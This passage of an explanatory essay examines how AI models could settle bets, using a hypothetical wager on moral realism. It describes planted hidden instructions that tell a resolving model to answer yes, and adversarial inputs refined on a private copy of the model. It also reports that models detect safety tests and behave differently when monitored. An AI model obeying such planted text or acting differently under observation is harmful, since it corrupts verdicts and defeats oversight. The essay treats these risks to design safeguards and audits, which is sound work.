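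TASTE also can't show whether the experts were right. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them, so a low score could mean that a model's judgment is worse than theirs or better. Ava and Ben would have the same problem if they tested candidate models by comparing their answers with those of philosophers.

### Asking the same question in different words

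A model that has found an answer should give the same answer however the question is phrased. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues tested this with moral dilemmas in a 2025 paper in *PNAS* and found that most of the models leaned towards answering no. A model might therefore say no when asked whether to act, and also say no when asked whether to do nothing. The models also had a stronger preference for inaction than people did.

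Nino Scherrer and colleagues had earlier given 28 models more than 1,300 moral scenarios, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the obvious answer. In ambiguous cases, most were uncertain. Some models were inconsistent even in clear cases because their answers changed with the wording. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

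A model that leans towards answering no would decide for Ben if asked "Is moral realism true?" and for Ava if asked "Is moral anti-realism true?" Their contract should therefore require the model to answer both questions, with the arguments in both orders, and should cancel the deal if the answers conflict. Consistent answers would rule out this source of error, but they could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

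### When agreement between models is evidence

Bentham's Bulldog proposes putting the same question to many models and trusting the answers they agree on, especially if they reached them by very different methods. But tests on checkable questions have shown that models often make the same mistakes. If two models agree about moral realism, researchers can't tell whether both are wrong.

Agreement among models is evidence for an answer only if it is more likely when the answer is true than when it is false. Suppose Ava and Ben give moral realism a 10 percent chance, and three models then all answer yes. The table shows how much Ava and Ben should change that estimate. The first two cases assume that each model has a 10 percent error rate.

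| How the models are related | How much likelier three yeses are if realism is true | Chance that realism is true, given three yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Their errors are unrelated | 729 times | 99% |
| They always give the same answer as each other | 9 times | 50% |
| Shared training makes them all say yes regardless | No likelier | 10% |

Ava and Ben would see three yeses in every case, so to tell the cases apart they would need to know how the models came to agree. Agreement should count for more if the developers used different methods and data, if the models started with opposite answers and changed them for reasons they could state, or if the models agreed on something that contradicts most of their training text. By that last standard, three yeses are weaker evidence than three noes would be, since most philosophers already say yes.

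Scherrer and colleagues found that models from commercial developers tended to agree with each other even on ambiguous moral scenarios, where people have no settled answer for the models to learn. The models more likely agree because they were trained in similar ways than because they discovered the same truth. A developer could investigate this by training a model on text with all discussion of metaethics removed and then asking it about moral realism. The model would still learn moral intuitions from novels and news reports, but it couldn't just repeat the opinion of professional philosophers.

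Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If equally capable models study the question at length and reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong and nobody can show which, so the contract should return the stakes.

### If the question turns out to be confused

In 1880 two physicists might have bet on how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Within a few decades most physicists had concluded that they didn't need an ether. A judge who knew that couldn't have ruled for the higher or the lower speed, because physicists had since learned that the bet rested on a false assumption.

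Something similar might happen to moral realism. Logical positivists thought moral claims had no factual content and so could be neither right nor wrong. Anthis gives an 87 percent probability that virtually all problems in contemporary philosophy are best treated as pseudo-problems, where each precise version of the question often has a straightforward answer. He is 97 percent confident that there is no morality apart from the actual or possible attitudes of moral agents. He wouldn't lower that figure if someone argued that realism is correct because different civilisations would converge on the same moral views, because he thinks that person would only be defining realism differently.

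If Anthis is right, Ava and Ben will have settled most of their bet when they choose a definition, which is another reason to write out the possible conclusions before signing. It also means that a model could answer that the question is ill-posed for either of two reasons. One is that the contract's words have two meanings with different answers. This is a drafting fault, and the fair response is to return the stakes. The other is that the words are clear, but the idea of moral facts independent of all minds makes no sense.

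In that second case, it isn't obvious that the deal should lapse. Ava wanted resources only if there were facts about how to do good. If the idea of such facts is confused, she is in the same position as if there were none, so she and Ben could agree to treat the finding as a no. If a confused question cancelled the deal instead, Ava would have a reason to argue after every no that the question had been confused, because she would avoid paying. Treating the finding as a no removes that reason, although Ben would still have a reason to argue after a yes that the question was confused.

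### A clause with more than two answers

The agreement also needs a rule for the answer "partly." If the model finds that there are facts about suffering but none about justice, the right payment depends on what Ava would do with the money. If she would spend it all on preventing suffering, she should probably receive the full stake, because facts about suffering are all she needs. If she would spend only half on that, half the stake is a sensible payment. The following clause assumes the second case.

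| Finding | Example of a conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Moral facts of every kind exist whatever anyone thinks | Ben pays 50 units |
| Partly | There are facts about suffering but none about justice | Ben pays 25 units |
| No | Moral claims try to state facts, but there are none | Ava pays the agreed sum |
| Ill-posed: false assumption | The idea of mind-independent moral facts makes no sense | Ava pays the same sum |
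| Ill-posed: unclear wording | "Whatever anyone thinks" has two meanings, with different answers | Stakes returned |
| Unsettled | The arguments on each side are about equally strong | Stakes returned |

To set Ava's payment, she and Ben have to estimate how likely each finding is. Suppose they put yes at 6 percent, partly at 8, no at 30, a false assumption at 26, and the two findings that return the stakes at a combined 30. Ben's expected payment is 0.06 × 50 + 0.08 × 25, or 5 units. Ava pays in 56 percent of cases, so her fair payment is 5/0.56, or about 8.9 units. If a false assumption cancelled the deal instead, she would pay only after a no, and her fair payment would be 16.7 units. Her expected payment is 5 units under either rule, so they can choose the rule that leaves less to argue about without either losing on average.

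Ava and Ben also have to distinguish a partial yes from a probable one. A model that is certain there are moral facts, but only about suffering, has given a partial yes. If it instead gives a 60 percent chance that there are moral facts of every kind, paying Ava part of the stake would reward a guess. The contract could require 90 percent confidence for any finding that triggers a payment and treat everything below that as unsettled. But Ava and Ben can check whether a model's 90 percent confidence is reliable only on questions with known answers. On moral realism, a model trained to sound confident could pass the threshold without having better reasons, so they should also ask it for the strongest argument against its conclusion and for what would change that conclusion.

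## Which model should decide, and how can its answer be protected?

Ava and Ben's clause covers every finding a model might reach but doesn't yet name the model. They could commit to one that exists today, or agree on how to pick a better one later. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (a16z crypto, January 2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argued for committing to a specific model.

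### Fixing the model when the market opens

Under Hall's plan, whoever opens a market specifies the exact version of a language model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. A blockchain records these choices before trading starts, and anyone who dislikes them can stay out. On the settlement date, the model runs with that prompt, and its output decides who gets paid. A model and prompt fixed this way are called a committed model.

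The plan would solve some of Polymarket's problems, because a committed model holds no UMA tokens or bets, and nobody can "clarify" the rules halfway through. Hall concedes several limits. The model may misread an article or invent a fact. Somebody could plant stories in the sources named in the prompt, which would be expensive at a major newspaper but perhaps feasible at a small one. A rich attacker could try to poison the model's training data long in advance. And if every market used a different model and prompt, traders would struggle to compare contracts, and their money would be spread thinly across them.

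Hall also wants people to decide what happens when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion he set out to remove, so the contract should specify in advance who has this power and when they may use it.

The article's publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in this business. It belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and led funding rounds in Gensyn in 2023 and October 2025, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn launched Delphi, which uses a similar design, three months after Hall's article. The article discloses that Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but the blockchain is the part of the design that Ava and Ben need least. They can specify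 the model and the prompt in an ordinary contract and each keep a signed copy. A public ledger is more useful when thousands of strangers trade.

On Delphi, the person who creates a market picks the model and writes the prompt. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that the creator also keeps a position in the market, and so has a stake in the model's answer. The creator earns 1.5 percent of the trading volume if the market settles successfully, which is a reason to avoid a null verdict. Traders can read the prompt before they bet, but they may not notice a slight slant. Gensyn found in its trials that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, and it now gives creators templates with spaces for definitions, sources and edge cases.

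### A committed model or a future one

Hall writes that the model doesn't have to be perfect but "has to be predictable", because traders can then allow for its tendencies. This works for an election because the result isn't available until officials have counted the votes, so the model's tendencies affect only the doubtful cases.

Ava or Ben could ask a committed model about moral realism before signing. If Ben saw it answer yes twenty times out of twenty, he wouldn't sign. If Ava asked and Ben didn't, she could get him to sign at a price that assumed he had a 10 percent chance of losing. The model's answer stays uncertain only if, on the verdict date, it will read something that doesn't exist yet, such as ten more years of philosophy. Even then, its current answer is probably a good guide. A deal about an uncheckable question therefore almost has to use a future model.

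Relying on a model that nobody has built yet has its own drawbacks. Ava and Ben can't test it on a few hundred settled questions before they sign, as they could with a committed model. Its developer might also acquire a stake in the answer or refuse to let the model judge bets.

For questions about events, the main drawback of a committed model is that it ages. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best model with open weights in early December 2026. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download and run a model whose weights are open.) Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured Kimi's lag from the date a closed model first matched its score. The lag grew from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4 to 93 days on December 3, because Kimi hadn't changed and no better open model had appeared in those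 29 days.

Another index suggests that models fall behind faster. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put Kimi three points behind the best closed model in October. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models by December 4. The index's publisher sometimes changes the tests behind it, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable. In any case, a model doesn't need to be the newest to read an election certificate, and a market that closes within a year loses little by committing to one model.

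### Open or secret

Two years before Hall's article, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a dilemma about AI judges. If the model is closed, outsiders can't verify how it works, so they have to trust its owner as they would any other company. If it is open, an attacker can download it, test inputs privately until one fools it, then use that input in the real case. Buterin (2024), in *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications*, calls for extreme caution with any system that makes an AI part of its rules.

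Ava is much more likely to find a document that misleads the model if she can practice on a private copy. Suppose each misleading document she writes has a 1 percent chance of turning the model's no into a yes. She has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that works if she can test 200 of them on her own copy, but only a 3 percent chance if she is limited to three queries.

Keeping the weights secret isn't enough, because an input that fools one model often fools another, so Ava could practise on a substitute. Buterin therefore also recommends strict limits on who may query the model and how often. His example is Worldcoin, which identifies people by their irises and accepts only images that its own cameras have signed. Ava and Ben's model could likewise accept only a file signed by the notary who runs the model.

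Buterin also proposed a compromise for the algorithms that rank social media posts. The site would publish a hash of its model now and the model itself perhaps a year later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. If a developer did this for Ava and Ben, neither could practise on the model before the verdict, and anyone could examine it afterwards. The developer could still practise on it, so the developer would need to have no stake in the result.

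Ava and Ben may not need secrecy if they close the file of evidence first and then use a model released after that date. By the time Ava could download the model, she could no longer add anything to the file. She might already have planted documents that fooled older models, and some might also fool the new one, but she couldn't have tested them on it. The parties should publish only the file's hash until the verdict, so that the model's developer can't train it on the contents.

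### Choosing the model by rule

A rule for selecting a future model has to be more exact than "the best one available", or it will repeat the mistake in Kalshi's contract on the top-ranked AI model. Naming the company that publishes the ranking may not be enough. Artificial Analysis publishes both indexes behind the Kimi figures. Kimi scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, on one index, but Fable 5.1 had already matched or beaten Kimi's score on the other. The rule should therefore name the index and its version. It should also set a test of judgement, because some leading models did little better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred.

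#### What open weights cost

Ava and Ben could require a model with open weights. Its developer couldn't withdraw or alter it after release, and anyone with enough computing power could re-run it. But by Raschka's estimate, open models were about three months behind closed ones in December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Parties who insisted on an American open model would have been about six months behind.

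A three-month gap matters little for a deal with a distant date. If the gap stays that size, Ava and Ben can set the verdict three months later and get an open model as able as the closed one they gave up. But the estimate compares models on general tests, not on philosophy, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Companies might also stop releasing their best weights.

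Holding a closed model's weights in escrow could help protect its answer. The developer would deposit a copy with a custodian, who would run it for the verdict and show it to approved checkers if someone objected. Developers guard their weights closely, and one deal between two people probably wouldn't persuade them to take the risk, though a large market might.

#### A panel of rivals

Voting among three models corrects few unintentional mistakes, because models tend to make the same ones. It protects better against a dishonest developer. If each of three developers has a 5 percent chance of tampering with its model, and they act independently, the chance that at least two do so, enough to control the vote, is about 0.7 percent.

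Requiring all three models to agree would prevent a false yes unless every developer had tampered. But Ben could then block a correct yes by corrupting just one model, which would cancel the deal and save him 50 units. A majority vote is the better choice if they are most worried about bribery.

### Why the same prompt can give two answers

A weakness in Hall's plan is that a loser who re-runs the model may get a different answer. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* pointed this out a week after his article.

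Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it usually picks each one partly at random from the most likely candidates. The contract can control this variation by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, or by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token.

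The rest comes from rounding. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, to get 0.8, the total would round to 101. A chip does thousands of such sums at once, and their order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling. The effect is usually negligible, but if yes and no are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can switch the answer, and the model then generates every later token from that different start.

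These differences are regular enough to reveal which software and hardware ran the model. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four software engines, six ways of calculating attention (a core step in these models) and three kinds of chip. At temperature zero, its method identified every component from the prompts and responses alone. A contract that names only the model therefore leaves part of the resolver unspecified.

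Engineers can remove the variation in a model's outputs. According to Bankless, the company EigenAI reported identical outputs in all 10,000 test runs, with only a small loss of speed. It replaced the usual mathematical software with versions that fix the order of the calculations, and it requires everyone to use the same model of chip. Gensyn says its system gives identical outputs even on different hardware.

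Repeatable answers stop Ben from rerunning the model until it says no, but they can also hide how close the decision was. If a model would answer yes with 60 percent of seeds and the contract happens to fix one of those seeds, the answer will be yes every time. Ava and Ben should specify twenty seeds and require at least 18 of them to give the same answer. With that model, Ava would then be paid only about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent under a simple majority. With a model that answers yes on 95 percent of seeds, she would still be paid about 92 percent of the time under the 18-seed rule.

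### Confirming which model ran

The notary may have to rent the model from a company that runs it on its own servers. The company could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and *NanoZK* (2026) observes that only contracts deter this today. A hash can confirm that the company has the right weights, but not that it used them to produce the answer.

#### Tests of behaviour

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a check in which an auditor sends ordinary requests to the service and compares the pattern of one-token answers with the pattern from a trusted copy. The audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens.

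This works against a company that swaps models to save money on every request, but someone who wants to change one valuable verdict can behave honestly the rest of the year. *One Token Is Enough* considers a provider that recognises known audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model. Ava and Ben's prompt would be even easier to recognise, since they wrote it years earlier.

#### Running it again

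If the model's weights are open, the parties can have other companies repeat the run. The contract would treat the first result as provisional and let anyone challenge it for, say, 30 days. In EigenAI's version, independent checkers run the model again inside secure hardware, and a provider whose answer doesn't match loses part of a deposit.

Checkers can catch most model substitutions without using identical equipment. *DiFR* (2025) replays a provider's output through a trusted copy of the model and finds that more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. Where a token differs, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. A different model would produce many more mismatches. But a check that allows even 2 percent of tokens to differ could miss a change to the one token that says yes or no. Checkers should therefore check that answer separately, and return the stakes if the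 trusted copy rates yes and no almost equally likely.

Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But renting it is cheap. Willison lists Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so a run that read 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost 60 cents, and twenty runs would cost $12. Ava and Ben could easily afford to repeat all twenty with three unrelated companies.

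#### Secure hardware

If the weights are closed, outsiders can't repeat the run. The developer could instead use a chip with a sealed area that keeps the program private and signs a statement of what it loaded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the parties then have to trust the chip maker's keys and software.

The parties also have to trust anyone with physical access to the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own paper on the secure mode of its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the mode protects against. That is acceptable for ordinary business data, but more worrying if the owner of the data centre has a large bet on the verdict.

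#### Proofs of the computation

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip, because it lets a developer show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a computation followed the agreed steps. Producing one takes far more computation than running the model, but the overhead is falling fast. In 2024 Buterin put it at less than four times for the multiplications that make up most of a model's computation, but about 200 times for the remaining steps.

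*Sable* (2026) compares later systems by their proving time per parameter and token. The earlier zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second on a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 10,000-token verdict would take about 65 minutes to prove. *Sable* takes between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths on a 32-billion-parameter model, or about three to four minutes for a verdict of the same length. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the model's weights. FlashProve does, and it works at a similar rate per active parameter on a much larger model, though with short texts.

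Ava and Ben could probably wait hours for one proof, so speed isn't their main obstacle. Song explains that most of these systems prove the computation of a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the real model uses rounded decimals. The two can give different results on long texts and near ties, and a verdict on moral realism might well be such a case.

Song's own system works with the model as it actually runs, and needed about 450 seconds of chip time to prove a response from a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. It saves computation by checking random samples, so at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch providers who cut costs, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. Ben's loss could depend on such a change, from "no" to "yes". Reducing the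 share that could be replaced to 10 percent multiplies the computation needed for the proof by about 6.6, and a long argument with one altered word would still pass.

A partial fix is to ask the model to read its finished argument and then give the finding in a separate one-word reply. Anyone who changed that word would be falsifying the entire reply. But for a deal written in December 2026, open weights and repeated runs are more practical.

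### Tampering with what the model reads

Even when the right model is run correctly, it can give a false verdict if someone has tampered with its evidence. An edited map was enough to settle one Polymarket contract. In September 2024, a trader spent about $7 million trying to push down the price of a Polymarket contract on the US election, because a second contract depended on that price. The attempt failed, but the trader would have collected $1.5 million if it had worked, according to *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

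The post proposes replacing such a price with a probability that a language model works out from many sources. In its simplest version, the model reads each source separately and the system takes a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the probability based on one source, w is the weight of that source, and the weights add up to 1. Faking one source can change its p by at most 1, so it can move the result P by at most w. With twenty equally weighted sources, the most it can move P is 5 percentage points. If the honest result were 60 percent and the contract required 90 percent, Ava would have to fake at least six sources.

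This limit comes from a proof about an average, not from measurements of how models behave, and it holds only if the sources are independent. If eight of the twenty websites copied the same news agency, one false report could move the result by up to 40 points. The limit also doesn't apply to a model that reads all the sources together.

#### Hidden instructions

A planted document can also contain instructions to the model. A web page might hide an instruction to answer yes in white text on a white background. People wouldn't see it, but the model receives it in the same stream as its real instructions and may obey it. According to ForkLog, Buterin warned that if an AI allocates funding, people will insert demands for all the money wherever they can. He was responding to a demonstration that a new ChatGPT feature could leak users' private data.

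Buterin's remedy is an open market of competing models with a human jury to evaluate them. A jury could recognise a hidden command, though it couldn't confirm the verdict on moral realism. As a simpler safeguard, Ava and Ben can also have the notary convert every document to plain text, show them both the complete file, and let them object to anything in it before the file closes.

They can also run the model again with each document left out in turn. If removing one document changes the finding, they should examine that document closely. With twenty documents, the twenty extra runs would cost about $12 in total at Kimi's prices. This test wouldn't catch two planted documents that made the same argument. It would also raise false alarms on checkable questions, where a single official record often should decide the answer.

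#### Choosing the sources

A list of approved sources keeps out most planted pages, and the post also suggests certifying that each page came from the site it is attributed to. One reader objected that a contract with such a list only relies on those sources, so it could use them directly, without the model. That is true for a question about a growth figure, but not for one about moral realism, because no source has the answer and somebody has to weigh the arguments.

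Trusted sources can also be late. Hall describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

For moral realism, the danger is that Ava could cheaply commission a thousand AI-written papers in its favour, and a model that searched the literature might mistake their number for a consensus. She and Ben could avoid this by restricting the model to a fixed collection of works published before they signed the agreement. Each could then add one brief of equal length on newer arguments, and a reply to the other's brief. The model would miss some new philosophy that neither of them mentioned, but each has a strong reason to include whatever helps their side.

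### A model clause

Ava and Ben could combine these choices in a clause like the following, with dates to suit their deal.

| Term | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Sources | The works listed in the contract, one brief and one reply from each party, all in plain text. The file closes on January 1, 2032, and the notary publishes its hash. |
| Model | The highest-scoring model on the named version of the named index, among those whose weights became public between January 2 and June 30, 2032, and which pass the agreed test of judgement. Neither party may have a financial interest in its developer. |
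| Prompt | The exact text attached to the contract, including the definition of moral realism and the table of possible findings. Half the runs ask whether realism is true and half ask whether it is false. |
| Date | The notary runs the model on September 1, 2032. |
| Number of runs | Twenty, with the listed seeds and settings, on the named software and chip. At least 18 must reach the same finding. |
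| Null verdict | The stakes go back if fewer than 18 runs agree, or if the agreed finding is that the question is unsettled or its wording unclear. |
| Fallback | Either party has 30 days to demand that two unrelated companies repeat the runs. If their findings don't match the notary's, or no model qualifies, the arbitrator applies the same rule to models released in the next six months. If that also fails, the stakes go back. |

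## How can an AI resolver's judgment be audited?

Under Ava and Ben's contract, the model must pass an agreed test of judgment, which they still have to write. The notary's certificate and the repeated runs can prove that the right model produced the verdict. But that model may reason carelessly, or favour one side because somebody trained it to. The best evidence of either problem comes from how it decides other cases.

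### Testing a model on other cases

The most direct test uses past questions whose answers the model can't have seen. An auditor who asks a 2032 model who won a 2028 election tests only its recall of the news. Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* avoided this by using only markets that closed after the models' training ended. For conjectures, an auditor could use results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. Each test needs new questions, because old ones tend to end up in the training data of later models.

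An auditor can check some of the work that goes into moral philosophy, even though the field has no answer key. She could take a sound argument, change the meaning of one word halfway through, and see whether the model detects the change. She could also ask it to summarise a living philosopher's view and have the philosopher grade the summary. A model that failed these tests would be a poor judge of moral realism, though one that passed might still be wrong about it.

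An auditor can test an AI resolver for favouritism by swapping the parties' names. Suppose Ben argues for moral realism and Ava argues against it. The auditor records the model's verdict, then exchanges the names while leaving the arguments unchanged. If Ava wins both times, the model is responding to her name rather than her case. A separate test should reverse the order of the briefs. Neither test can detect a bias towards moral realism, because a model trained to say that realism is true would rule for whoever argued for it, regardless of the names or the order.

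An auditor can reword a question without changing its meaning and check that the verdict stays the same. A model that answered no to everything would pass this test, so the auditor also needs to make small changes that should reverse the answer. Suppose the rules of Beth and Bill's deal on space resources require ownership to be permanent. The model should answer no if the evidence file shows that governments have granted 99-year leases, and yes if the leases in that file are changed to outright sales.

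Developers have a stake in many of the questions people bet on, such as whose model tops a ranking. The auditor can write two versions of 100 such disputes, one naming the developer and the other naming a rival. Suppose the verdict changes in 12 of the pairs, and 10 of those changes favour the developer. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the developer about 2 percent of the time. A company could have a stake even in a question as abstract as Ava and Ben's, since one that sells moral advice might well prefer a model that believes in moral facts.

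### How many clean tests are enough?

Under Ava and Ben's original terms, an error rate of 0.9 percent wipes out Ben's expected gain, so he will want to know how many tests it takes to show that a model's error rate is lower than that.

If a model errs with probability p, its chance of making no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that errs 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of making no errors in 100 tests, but only a 5 percent chance in 300, so 300 tests without an error are good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. In general, if a model makes no errors in n tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the fact that e⁻³ is about 0.05. For a limit of 0.9 percent, Ben needs 3/0.009, or about 330 tests, if the model makes no errors, and more if it makes any.

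| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Tests needed for a 0.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/n | about 330 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 530 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 860 |

The parties should choose a row before testing starts, because the 95 percent figure no longer holds if they keep adding tests until the record looks good enough. A good model can also fail the first row. One that errs only once in 1,000 cases has a 28 percent chance of making at least one error in 330.

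Trying several models makes it more likely that an unreliable one will pass. Suppose ten candidates each err 1 percent of the time, which is too often. Each has a 3.6 percent chance of making no errors on 330 test questions, so there is a 31 percent chance that at least one of them passes. Ava and Ben can fix this by retesting the model they choose on 330 new questions.

The questions also have to be independent. Many of Kota's were different outcomes of a single market, and a model that misreads an event may get every question about it wrong. If 330 questions came from only 30 events, the record could be equivalent to as few as 30 independent tests, which would put the upper limit on the error rate at 10 percent. The answer key has to be accurate too. If 1 percent of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model has only about a 4 percent chance of matching all 330. Someone should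 recheck every mismatch without knowing which answer was the model's.

All this takes little computing but a lot of people's time. At Kimi's prices, 330 long runs would cost about $200, but an expert spending 13 minutes on each question would need about 72 hours to prepare the answers. Models that settle questions from the news will often fail anyway. FutureSearch's expert found four errors in only 100 answers.

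#### A clean record on the wrong questions

The rule of three limits the likely error rate only for the kind of question tested. An auditor who had tested Kota's models only on sports questions would have expected an error rate below one in 12, but the error rate on questions about companies was above one in three.

Questions about moral realism differ from sports questions much more than questions about company news do. To rely on the model's record for moral realism, Ben has to believe that whatever makes the model right about growth figures also makes it right about moral facts. The 330 tests provide no evidence for that belief, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't either.

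Random tests are also poor at finding a rare bias. If somebody has trained a model to misjudge one question in 10,000, a set of 330 random questions has only a 3 percent chance of including such a question. Ava and Ben should therefore choose many of their questions from ethics and metaethics, even though they can check only the model's consistency and care in those areas.

### Letting two models argue

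An arbitrator who knows less philosophy than the model can't easily tell whether its argument is sound. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to help such a judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The developer trains two copies of a model to win debates in which they defend opposite answers to a question. The copies take turns making short statements and attacking each other's, and then the judge picks a winner.

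Chess shows why this might work. A beginner can't check a grandmaster's claim that White is winning, because Black has too many possible replies. If a second grandmaster plays Black's best replies, the beginner only has to follow one game to checkmate. Similarly, a debater can point to the weakest step in a long argument, and the judge needs to check only that step. In Irving and colleagues' analysis of computational complexity, a judge who can do a modest amount of calculation can use one adviser to settle problems in the class NP, whose answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, she can settle problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

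The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last step right. In practice, debate also relies on a lie being harder to defend than to expose. That may not hold if a dishonest debater spreads a flaw across so many steps that an equally capable opponent can't find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version of debate, one model breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. But the proof covers only stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions wouldn't change because of tiny errors in the probabilities.

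A debate about moral realism might narrow the dispute to one premise, such as the claim that agony is bad regardless of what anyone thinks. That would help the arbitrator see exactly what the verdict depended on, but she would still have no conclusive test of whether the premise was true.

#### What happened when people tried it

Debate made judges more accurate in early experiments. In the 2018 paper, a program shown six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59 percent of the time, and 89 percent when two debaters chose the pixels. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debates raised accuracy from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent when weaker models were the judges.

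*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Ava and Ben's situation because its judges already had strong opinions. They assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over a single adviser. On COVID-19, judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points, while sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong, gained about 5.

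Oversight by a weaker model also helps less as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. The gap was 400 Elo points, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in 11 games. Oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other games. Kota's models gained nothing from reading each other's reasoning, but nobody had assigned them opposite sides.

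The value of a verdict depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose the arbitrator gives moral realism a 10 percent chance and the realist wins the debate. She should raise her estimate to 45 percent if she judges debates correctly 88 percent of the time, but only to 21 percent if she is right 70 percent of the time. Nobody knows which figure applies to philosophy, because all these experiments used questions with known answers.

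#### Persuasion without truth

Debate helps a judge only if true answers are easier to argue for. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't show whether the AI moved people towards the truth. When two equally skilled models debate, much of their skill may cancel out. But when one model writes a verdict with reasons, no equally skilled opponent argues back, so finding the reasons convincing gives the arbitrator very little evidence that the verdict is correct.

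I would therefore use debate to look for faults in the verdict, not to replace it. A second model of similar ability would criticize the first model's reasoning, and the arbitrator would rule only on faults she could confirm for herself, such as an invented source, a contradiction or a departure from the contract's definition. The auditor can also test this arrangement by giving the arbitrator some verdicts with known faults, having a strong model defend them, and counting how many the arbitrator accepts.

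### Models that suspect a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when the stakes are real. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Several properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models before their release.

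*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. A model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would, but if Ava and Ben's model changes its behavior when monitored, 330 clean tests show only how well it judges when it thinks someone is watching.

An AI resolver may judge a case differently when it suspects a test. The parties to an agreement can reduce this problem by making the real case look like the tests. A notary could mix their file with 99 similar test files and leave the names and stakes out of every prompt. If the model then suspects that all 100 are tests, its suspicion does no harm, because it has the same reason to be careful with each. The files have to be equally realistic, since inconsistent data can give a test away.

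Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. The reasoning that Ava and Ben read might therefore leave out whatever decided the verdict.

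#### Bias that screening misses

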